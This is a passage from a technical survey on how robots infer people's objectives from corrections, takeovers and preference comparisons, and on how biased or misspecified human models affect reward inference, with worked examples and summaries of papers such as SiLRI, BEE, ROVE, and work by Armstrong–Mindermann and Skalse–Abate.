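The same algebra works for reward weights, including those in the mug example. Suppose the correct weights are −0.5 on height and 0 on distance. Before the push, the error is (0.5, 0). The gradient is the change in features with the signs reversed, or (0.3, 0.1). With α = 1, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the error shrinks from 0.5 to 0.22.

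If the person repeats the same clumsy push, the left-hand side becomes exactly 0 and the error stays at 0.22. The weight on height improves by 0.1, but the weight on distance gets worse by the same amount. Halving α for the second push would reduce the error to 0.16. Updating only the weight on height after both pushes, with α = 1, would reduce it to 0.1.

Nobody can check the condition while a real robot is learning, because it contains the unknown θ*. Designers instead use it in advance to choose a loss that should satisfy it for as many kinds of human input as possible. No choice of α can help if the feedback points away from the correct parameters, because e · ∇L(θ) is then negative. Different weights in a neural network can also produce the same behaviour, so distance from one particular θ* may be a poor measure of how well the robot performs.

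### Turning corrections into comparisons

A robot can also be more cautious about what it infers from a correction. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, though it may still be far from ideal. Wang's method turns each correction into a set of comparisons and trains a model to give the preferred behaviour a higher score. These scores serve as an estimate of the person's hidden objective.

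Some comparisons are between the corrected motion and the rest of the robot's original plan, either as a whole or at 30 matching points. Others are between moments before the person stepped in. People usually intervene because things are getting worse, so Wang ranks earlier moments above later ones. But a robot may make good progress before it goes wrong, so a second version lets the score rise to a peak and then fall, and estimates where the peak was.

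Wang tested the method on 876 corrections from 120 people. Since nobody can observe a person's true scores, the tests were indirect. One was to infer the person's goal from about 2,500 positions in the workspace, and the other was to forecast corrections. Comparisons with the original plan were particularly useful for inferring the goal, while those from before the intervention were better for forecasting. A combination of two models, one for each kind of comparison, did well on both tests, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

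### Takeovers when the objective is already known

Most recent work on takeovers, including the three systems below, uses them to improve a policy without inferring what the person wants. The engineers already know what counts as success, such as a charger in its socket, and they reward the robot for achieving it. Takeovers help the robot earn this reward but don't change it, so an owner who takes over to hang a packet of snacks on a different hook cannot teach the robot a new objective.

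The simplest way to learn from takeovers is to imitate them, as a method called HG-DAgger does, but the robot then also copies the operator's hesitation and overshooting. Reinforcement learning can do better than the operator, but on its own it needs too many attempts for a physical robot. All three systems combine the operator's guidance with reinforcement learning, and they differ in how they select which parts of the guidance to rely on.

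### Trusting operators where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, look at how consistently operators act in each situation. When operators pick up a decorative knot, they all make similar movements. When they try to hang it on a small hook, their movements vary much more. The method, SiLRI, keeps the robot close to the operators' average action in the first situation and gives it more freedom in the second. For each situation s, it trains the policy π to minimise

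[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

Here Q is the expected total reward after an action, and β(s) is a neural network's estimate of the operators' average action. The multiplier λ(s) sets how important it is to stay close to that average. It rises when the robot strays beyond a limit based on how much the operators' own actions vary, and falls towards zero when the robot stays within that limit.

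SiLRI trains a small network rather than a vision-language-action model. Zhao and colleagues tested it on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm, starting each task with 20 demonstrations. On the knot task, its success rate reached 100% after 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as it trained on more poor takeovers.

The trained robots then made 15 attempts at each of four tasks, both normally and with someone moving the object at a critical moment. In the bin-closing task, this disturbance reduced HG-DAgger's success rate from 93% to 7%, but SiLRI's only from 100% to 93%. SiLRI's success rate dropped more in the knot task, from 100% to 53%.

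Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% late in training, while HG-DAgger's varied more between the two operators. But each operator trained each method only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

SiLRI uses a single measure of the operator's consistency for the whole action, but an operator may be precise in some dimensions and erratic in others. When plugging in a charger, for example, they may always turn one joint by the same amount but move another differently each time. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates consistency separately for each dimension.

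In BEE, a vision-language-action model called π₀.₅ proposes the next short sequence of movements, and a smaller policy adjusts it. The large model stays fixed during this training. A third network, the correction model, learns from takeovers how operators change the proposals. For each dimension i, it predicts the corrected value cᵢ and the spread σᵢ of the operators' corrections. Training then pushes the smaller policy towards high-reward actions a that satisfy

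(1/D) · Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ ε

where D is the number of dimensions and ε is a fixed limit. On the charging task, the spread differed by a factor of about three between the most consistent joint and the most variable one. Because the formula squares the spread, the same deviation counts about nine times as much in the consistent joint.

Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with the original π₀.₅ model and two other methods for improving it, RLT and DSRL. RLT also learns from takeovers, but it records the operator's action as if the large model had proposed it. DSRL steers the large model by choosing the random noise from which the model generates actions, and it cannot use takeovers. The table gives success rates over 60 attempts per task.

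| Task | π₀.₅ alone | RLT | DSRL | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 93% | 100% |
| Hanging up a packet of snacks | 0% | 22% | 13% | 85% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 32% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28% | 77% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 38.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% | 91.2% |

Much of BEE's lead comes from the snack task. BEE beat RLT by less on the cloth and bowl tasks, where results also varied considerably between rounds of testing. The charger and cloth scores cover only the final, delicate phase of each task.

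The results also depend on a limited data budget of 90 episodes per real task and 45 for the simulated one. RLT reached 97% on the charging task with about three times as much training data, so BEE's advantage there was mainly that it learned faster.

A more direct test of the central idea replaced the separate limits with a single limit for the whole action. The success rate was unchanged on the charging task but fell far below BEE's on the snack task. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained π₀.₅ to copy the corrections on the charging task, its success rate fell from 90% to 63%, which suggests that plain imitation can do harm.

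Both SiLRI and BEE treat consistency as a sign of quality, but consistent corrections can be wrong. If an operator always overshoots the socket by two millimetres, their corrections vary little, and the limit holds the robot close to the error. BEE's estimates of consistency are also less reliable where there are few corrections. Zhao and colleagues leave learning from several operators to future work.

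### Separating hesitation from recovery

Some operator errors predictably occur just after a takeover. *ROVE* (2026), a project by XPENG Robotics and three universities, deals with these errors. Its operators control a humanoid robot with a motion-capture system and a virtual-reality headset, and have to match their posture to the robot's before they take over. Once in control, even skilled operators tend to hesitate or pull a hand back before they make progress.

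ROVE divides each attempt into three stages. The robot first acts alone, then the operator adapts to the robot's posture, and then the operator recovers from the problem and completes the task. ROVE deducts one point for each timestep and 500 for a failure. It also deducts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage, so the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling both count as part of a failure, but the recovery does not.

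ROVE uses these rewards to learn a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come from any given moment. Because engineers designed the rewards, the value function does not measure the operator's preferences. Learning it is difficult because the data mixes good and bad behaviour. If half the attempts from some position go on to score −100 and the other half −500, an ordinary average gives the position a value of −300, which underestimates what a competent robot could achieve.

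ROVE instead uses expectile regression, which gives more weight to outcomes that are better than the current estimate. If better outcomes count nine times as much as worse ones, the value in this example is −140. This optimistic estimate can overvalue an action that succeeded by luck, for instance if a badly aimed slice of bread bounces into a toaster.

The value function then identifies actions that improve the robot's prospects. ROVE labels the best 30% of action sequences as good and the rest as bad, and trains a vision-language-action model on both. When the robot is working, ROVE steers the model towards the kind of actions labelled good, so the robot can learn from a takeover without copying all of it.

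The tests used 20 attempts at erasing marks from a whiteboard and 30 at putting bread into a toaster. Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than a model trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated, as the operators had.

A further test on the whiteboard task measured the effect of separating adaptation from recovery. With the other settings unchanged, moving the 500-point penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the operator's fumbling counted as part of the recovery, reduced the success rate from 65% to 50%. This supports the separation, but the difference is only three successes in 20 attempts.

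## Can a robot learn people's systematic errors along with their objectives?

An operator who always overshoots a socket by two millimetres is making a systematic error, or bias. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, a bias shifts the feedback in the same direction every time, so more feedback only makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose the person in the mug example cares about the laptop, and the robot assumes β = 1. If random slips make the person pick path B 40% of the time, ten typical answers contain six As and four Bs, and the robot becomes 88% sure of the true hypothesis. Now suppose the person sits at an angle from which path A seems to pass closer to the laptop than path B does, so they pick B 60% of the time. After ten typical answers, the robot is 88% sure of the false hypothesis, that they want the short way. After a hundred, it is practically certain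 of the true hypothesis in the first case and the false one in the second.

A robot that knew about the bias could correct for it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people usually underestimate how long a task will take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead assumes a weakness for immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

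### Biases as changes to the planning equation

To correct a bias, the robot needs a precise description of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe biases as changes to the Bellman update, the equation a perfect planner uses to work out how good each state is:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here V(s) is the total reward the planner can expect from state s onwards. For each action a, the sum runs over the states s′ that might follow, weighted by their probability P. Each contributes an immediate reward r and its own value V(s′), which the discount factor γ reduces slightly because it lies in the future. The planner takes the best action and repeats the update until the values stop changing.

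Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann-weighted average gives the familiar person who makes random errors. Changes to the other parts of the equation give biases:

- **Short-sightedness** changes how much the future counts. The person uses a lower γ, or performs only h updates and so ignores everything more than h steps ahead. Such an operator may drive a delivery robot into the shorter of two corridors, although a locked door further along will force it to turn back.
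- **False beliefs about how the robot moves** change the probabilities. People who overestimate their control act as if the likeliest outcome were likelier still, which Chan and colleagues represent by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling. If a gripper holds on to a wet glass 80% of the time, an operator with n = 3 acts as if it did so 98% of the time. They will lift the glass carelessly, and a robot that thinks they know the true risk will infer that they don't much mind broken glass.
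- **Attitudes to risk** change the rewards. In one version, a gain of r feels like log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size feels like −c · log(1 + r), where a larger c means a stronger aversion to losses.

Suppose a loss-averse operator can send an arm along a slow path worth 2 points for certain, or along a quick path worth 10 points if the arm arrives cleanly and −4 if it bumps a shelf. The two outcomes of the quick path are equally likely, so it is worth 3 points on average. But an operator with c = 2 values it at −0.4 and the slow path at 1.1, so they choose the slow path. A robot that assumes the operator plans perfectly will infer that a bump is worth −6 points or less.

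### A known bias can make behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues tested eight such changes, including the Boltzmann one, on simulated people, because nobody can assign a bias to a real person. In 20 small, randomly generated decision problems, the robot had to identify the simulated person's objective from 64 possibilities. It knew the type and strength of the person's bias.

Seven of the eight biases, at some strength, let the robot learn more from an imperfect person than from a perfect planner, given enough data. The exception was the distortion of gains and losses. But many settings of the biases made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

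A person's bias can help a robot learn their objective, as in the example of a short-sighted walker on an icy grid. The grid contains holes and two rewards, one worth 4 and the other worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner walks around a hole towards the larger reward in both cases, so a robot cannot learn from the path what the smaller one is worth. A walker who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A robot that knows the walker is short-sighted can therefore tell the two objectives apart.

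The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four equally likely objectives, where identifying a driver's objective takes two bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their objective, so the robot learned less than 0.01 bits from them. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the robot learned about one bit from them.

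Even random errors can help the robot learn, because their frequency shows how strong a preference is. A perfect planner always picks path A over path B, whether A is much better or only slightly better. If a person with a known β of 2 picks A 88% of the time, the robot can work out that A's reward is higher by 1.

### The cost of assuming random errors

The walker also shows how a robot with the wrong human model can misjudge rewards. Someone who looks at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the larger reward and heads for the smaller one. A Boltzmann-rational person would probably do this only if the smaller reward were worth nearly as much. A robot that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model therefore overestimates the smaller reward, and each further walk seems to confirm that estimate.

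In the random problems, this kind of mistake did far more harm than correctly modelled biases did. Sometimes the robot would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. Chan and colleagues found that the wrong model also did serious harm in the driving simulation.

A rough model of the bias is often enough to improve learning. A robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still tended to do better than one that assumed random errors. So did a robot that confused the two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a limited number of steps. But the robot needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a perfect planner. Each simulated person had only one bias, whereas a real operator may be short-sighted, overconfident and afraid of breaking things at once.

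### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a bias

Since designers cannot list every bias in advance, they might hope that a robot could learn the biases and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can never achieve this. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's behaviour depends on two hidden things. One is the reward function R, and the other is a planner, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's biases.
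2. Suppose the robot already knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Further observation can then teach it nothing.
3. Every combination of planner and reward function that produces this policy fits the evidence perfectly.
4. For any reward function whatsoever, there is a planner that produces this policy. The evidence therefore rules out no objective.

Suppose a person always steers mugs around the laptop. They may be a rational planner who wants to protect the laptop. They may be an anti-rational planner who wants mugs to pass over the laptop and always chooses the worst way to achieve that. Or they may be an indifferent planner who would steer around the laptop whatever they wanted, in which case their objective could be anything.

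When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The anti-rational explanation is the rational one with the sign of the reward reversed twice, once in the objective and once in the planner. These reversals add almost nothing to the program's length, so preferring the simplest explanation cannot distinguish an objective from its opposite.

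The indifferent explanation is simpler still. Its program needs little more than a description of the policy, and any program that fits the evidence must contain enough information to produce that policy. The true explanation is probably longer because it must also specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

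This last step is the weakest, since Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They exclude such contrived languages but give no precise test for what counts as contrived. The problem of the reversed objective doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more dangerous because a robot that made this mistake would pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

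More environments would not help either, because they can reduce the ambiguity between objectives only if the robot already knows how the person plans.

One objection is that people work out each other's wishes every day and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a robot could succeed with a few modest assumptions of the same kind.

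### Learning a bias across many tasks

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions. In both, the person plans the same way on similar tasks. An anti-rational planner can be just as consistent, so each set includes a further assumption. In the first, the robot knows the person's objective on some of the tasks, and in the second, the person is close to optimal.

Both methods model the person's planning with a neural network whose layers imitate Bellman updates. The first method trains the network on 7,000 tasks with known objectives until it reproduces the person's choices. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the guessed rewards on 1,000 other tasks until the predicted choices match the person's actual choices. The second method trains the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's choices.

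The tests used grid worlds and twelve simulated people. Six always followed their plans. One of them planned perfectly, and the other five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about where a move would lead. The other six planned in the same ways but also made random errors. The table shows the average reward the robot earned by pursuing the inferred objective, as a percentage of the maximum.

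| How the robot models the person | People who follow their plan | People who also make random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes a perfect planner | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the bias from known objectives | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns the bias from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, assumes a perfect planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

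On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming either standard model. But for people who followed their plan, it worked no better than assuming they had no bias. An exact calculation with the same false assumption worked better than both, because the network is an inaccurate planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the bias helps it.

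The benefit was clearest with people who made random errors and also gave too much weight to immediate rewards. With them, the first method earned about 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 76% for the network that assumed they were Boltzmann-rational.

The experiment also confirmed that an assumption like near-optimality is needed. When Shah and colleagues skipped the initial training on perfect planners and learned everything together, the robot earned only 3% of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids with the same rewards. It correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version with initial training. A robot can therefore predict people well and still be badly wrong about what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies.

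### Modelling people as creatures of habit

Another approach is to keep the Boltzmann-rational model but let its rationality parameter, β, vary from state to state, as *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes. This can describe an operator who is careful near a laptop and careless elsewhere, but not one who reliably makes the same wrong move, because no β makes a worse action more likely than a better one.

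Laidlaw and Dragan's model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, can describe that operator. It applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but sticks to whichever one they have.

Suppose a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the shortest. If the robot knows they want the shortest walk, the Boltzmann-rational model treats the four days as unrelated slips and still predicts B for the fifth. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicts A, because the first four days are evidence of a habit.

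Laidlaw and Dragan compute this distribution by training a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers. Each list stands for a different policy, or way of behaving. They reward the network for policies that do well and differ from one another, which requires no human data as long as the objective is known. The robot then watches a person and infers which of these policies fit the person's behavior.

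The Boltzmann policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model was no better than chance at predicting a player's next action. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other players, although it could adapt to each player only during the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

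It also helped an artificial player cooperate with a simulated partner. Artificial players that could remember their partner's earlier actions did no better than those that couldn't. This weakens the case that adapting to individual habits caused the improvement, though Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that players with memory may be harder to train.

These tests don't show that the model can be used to infer what people want, because the game's objective was already known. If the robot doesn't know why someone walks to work, four days on route A could reflect habit or a liking for the park along the way. The model does suggest that the robot should learn less from repeated choices. In the mug example with β = 2, four independent choices of path A multiply the odds that the laptop matters by exp(8), or about 3,000. If the person made one such choice and then repeated it from habit, the odds should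 rise only by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4.

### Do people judge results or decisions?

A robot that learns from comparisons can also have a systematically wrong model of how people make them. Designers usually assume that people comparing short clips of robot behaviour prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a clip fell short of the best available ones. Judging by regret is not necessarily an error, but it misleads a robot that assumes people are comparing sums of rewards.

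One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. If a scrape scores −5 and a crash −100, the first clip totals 0 and the second −5, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first, although most would surely prefer the second.

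If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the total reward still available from a state under the best decisions. The first car starts safe and ends in front of the wall, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could not avoid the scrape, so V(start) is −5 and its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model puts the difference between two regrets into the Boltzmann formula, so the clip with less regret is more likely to win.

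If results depend on chance, regret measures the expected result of each decision. A robot that throws a cup onto a shelf and happens to land it upright may have a high sum of rewards, but it also has high regret.

The two models can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes towards a goal. Adding 2 points to every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same answers as before. But the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it will avoid the goal for as long as it can. The regret model predicts different answers after the change, because the change affects which decisions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, and that comparisons based on summed reward may not.

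The researchers also collected comparisons from real people in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, and led to better behaviour. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines the case where people judge by regret but the robot assumes they judge by summed reward. The robot then learns how much worse each action is than the best one, and treats this as the reward.

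Regret has drawbacks too. It relies on people recognising good decisions, which is doubtful for a novice watching an unfamiliar robot. It is also harder to compute, because the robot has to work out the best behaviour for every reward function it considers.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in robotics. Five volunteers compared clips with the summed reward displayed above each one. For one kind of pair, most preferred the clip with the lower sum because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This is consistent with regret, but the volunteers may also have cared about smooth movement, which the engineers' reward function left out.

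### Training people to fit the model

Designers can help people answer in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried three ways to do this without changing what people want. The first displayed each clip's summed reward or regret, the second taught people to calculate it, and the third changed only the question. For summed reward, "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret it became "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

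All the tasks were grid worlds. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had 9 or 10. The table compares each group with people who received no such help.

| Change | Model people should follow | Did answers fit that model better? | Did the robot learn a better objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
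| Teach people to calculate it | Summed reward | Yes | No, a worse one |
| Teach people to calculate it | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then switch to a new task | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people, then switch to a new task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | Regret | No clear effect | Yes |

Displaying the number is impractical outside an experiment, because the designer would need to know the objective already. Teaching is more realistic, especially if people can learn the method on one task and use it on another. This worked for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. Participants taught regret also found it harder to concentrate, and they had less room to improve because people's answers were already fairly close to regret without teaching.

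The third row shows that people can follow the model faithfully and still teach the robot the wrong objective. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happens because summed reward cannot identify some objectives. It is therefore better to train people to follow an informative model than one that is merely convenient. Chan and colleagues go further and suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task, since this may reveal more about their objective.

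The evidence for changing the question is weaker. The effects on people's answers were small, and in a variant of the task with unpredictable jumps, neither new question significantly moved answers towards its intended model. In all these experiments, participants had learned an objective that the researchers chose. People who are still working out what they want from a household robot may find it harder to separate their preferences from the method they have been taught.

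Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave robots to future work. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a related idea to a simulated robot that carries coffee. The study compares questions with and without an explanation to guide the answer. Participants were again told the objective in advance, which was to keep the mug upright and close to the table and to stay away from the laptop and the person. They saw the motions in simulation because a real robot could not safely carry out arbitrary ones. Filtering out the dangerous motions would have removed the examples of bad behaviour that reward models need.

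## How wrong can the model of the person be before the inferred objective fails?

No model of a person's errors and habits will match the person exactly. If a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong inferred objective, every improvement in the model makes the robot safer. But if it can lead to a completely wrong objective, a robot could predict a person's behaviour almost perfectly and still pursue something they don't want.

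### Measuring the two errors

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the human model with the resulting error in the inferred objective.

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the human model as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy the person follows and the one the robot assumes. For each action, they divide its true probability by its assumed probability and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the person takes that action. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and large if the person often does things the model treats as very unlikely.

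In the mug example, a robot that assumes β = 2 expects a person who cares about the laptop to pick path A 88% of the time. If they really pick it 81% of the time, the gap is

0.81 · ln(0.81 / 0.88) + 0.19 · ln(0.19 / 0.12) = 0.02

For a longer task, Hong and colleagues average the gap over the states the person visits.

The error in the objective is the squared distance between the inferred weights and the true ones. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the robot infers (0.8, 0), the distance is 0.2 and the error is 0.04.

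### A tiny gap with a large error

Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred objective when actions are continuous, as in choosing how far from the laptop to carry a mug. For any human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every objective, but for whom the distance between the inferred and true weights is at least half the largest possible.

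Suppose the robot sees somebody carry the mug exactly 17.3 cm from the laptop and infers that they care about the laptop. Now suppose the person doesn't care about it but has an odd liking for clearances very close to 17.3 cm, and otherwise behaves as the model predicts. Because the range is so narrow, this liking hardly affects the average gap between the model and the person, and narrowing the range further brings the gap as close to zero as desired. But the robot's only evidence comes from inside that range, where the model is badly wrong.

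This could happen only if the actions the robot recorded were exactly the ones in which the person behaved oddly. Hong and colleagues therefore consider it unlikely in practice and look for conditions that rule it out.

### When a better model guarantees a better objective

Their second result is more encouraging. If the assumed and true policies are both strongly log-concave with constant c, then

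expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) · policy gap

With c = 1, a gap of 0.02 limits the expected squared error to 0.04, so the typical distance between the inferred and true weights is at most 0.2. Halving that limit to 0.1 requires reducing the squared error to 0.01, and therefore the gap to 0.005, a quarter of the original.

This is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the gap grows roughly with the square of the error in the predicted probabilities. In the mug example, the gap falls to about 0.004 if the person picks A 85% of the time instead of 81%. Halving the prediction error therefore roughly halves the limit on the distance.

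Strong log-concavity requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the weights, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve then has a single peak, and weights far from that peak fit the person's behaviour noticeably worse.

The bound follows from comparing how well the inferred and true weights fit the data. With plenty of data, the policy gap is how much worse the robot's model fits at the true weights than a perfect description of the person would. The inferred weights fit best, but their fit can exceed that of the true weights by at most this gap. If the two sets of weights are a distance d apart, log-concavity means the true weights fit worse by at least (c / 2) · d², so (c / 2) · d² can be no larger than the gap.

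The guarantee weakens as c shrinks, and c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the weights. For a choice between two paths at β = 2, the curvature is 4 · P(A) · P(B). This is 0.42 if A's reward is higher by 1, but only 0.01 if it is higher by 3, because the person then picks A 99.8% of the time. Such consistent choices show that the person prefers A, but not how strongly. With c = 0.01, a gap of 0.02 allows a squared error of 4, or a distance of 2.

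Log-concavity can also fail. It requires that once an increasing weight has made an action less attractive, the action never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares with one unknown weight between 0 and 10. Moving up from the centre is best if the weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve has two peaks. The condition also fails when two objectives produce the same behaviour, since weights far from the true ones then fit that behaviour just as well.

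Hong and colleagues set this last problem aside by assuming that the demonstrations identify a single objective. They also don't guarantee how the robot will behave in a new environment. An environment can magnify a small difference between two reward functions. For example, a slight error in the weight on directness could send the robot through a dangerous shortcut that didn't exist before.

### Tests of the encouraging result

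Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases cause the kind of failure in the first theorem by having the robot infer a single number. In three small gridworlds, that number was the reward for reaching a goal past patches of lava. A nearer stopping point offered a smaller reward, and moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated people underestimated that risk or gave too little weight to the future, while the robot assumed they planned correctly apart from random errors. As the policy gap grew, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally.

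The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. As they gradually shifted the robot's model of the person from a near-optimal player towards this policy, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, with no sudden failures.

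These results support the claim that ordinary biases are less dangerous than the artificial one in the first theorem. But each improvement to the robot's model mixed in more of the correct answer, which is an unusually convenient way for a model to improve. Designers who improve a real model may fix one bias and leave another that it used to cancel out, which could make the inferred objective worse. The robot also had little opportunity to mistake one preference for another, because only one number was unknown.

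### Getting the ranking right

A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose a person gives clearance from the laptop a weight of 0.1, no other feature matters, and the robot infers −0.1. The squared error is only 0.04, as in the example above, but the robot steers towards the laptop. If the robot infers 10 instead, the squared error is about 98, but the robot ranks every path as the person does.

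In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) judge an inferred reward function by how it ranks policies. In a strict test, it must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function. In a weaker test, only the best policies must be the same under both functions. Skalse and Abate then work out which errors in the human model are harmless, given unlimited data.

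The table covers three standard models. A person who fits the last one maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Model the robot assumes | The best policies are certain to be right if the person … | The whole ranking is certain to be right if the person … |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | fits the model exactly | (never certain) |
| Boltzmann-rational | sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
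| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | fits the model with any size of bonus |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates much more human error than the assumption that people are always optimal. A person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as the best action is still their most common choice in every state. A person whose viewing angle makes them pick the worse path 60% of the time doesn't meet this condition.

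A wrong β is harmless in this analysis because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. Skalse and Abate consider only what the robot concludes in the end, so their result is consistent with the evidence that overestimating β is risky when feedback is limited. Their guarantees also require a reward function flexible enough to reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, which a weighted sum of two or three features often can't do.

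### How small errors can reverse the ranking

Requiring an exact match is strict, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how much two rankings differ. They remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking, scale what remains to the same size, and calculate the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated.

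They prove that, by this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the predicted policy can reverse the ranking. This applies to any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one. At β = 2, a person picks path A 50.5% of the time if its reward is 0.01 higher than the alternative's and 49.5% if it is 0.01 lower, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one case for the other.

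If the robot gets such a preference backwards, the person loses little only if the preference really is weak. Somebody with strong preferences who answers almost at random could behave the same way, and they would lose a great deal.

Errors in two other parts of the human model can be just as harmful. One is the discount factor γ, which sets how much the person values the future. Suppose an objective gives 900 points for entering a doorway and deducts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with γ = 0.9, the penalty counts as 900, so the reward and penalty cancel out and don't affect their behaviour. For a person with γ = 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, so they lose 10 points by using the doorway and may take a long detour to avoid it. A robot that assumes γ = 0.9 will look for some other explanation of the detour.

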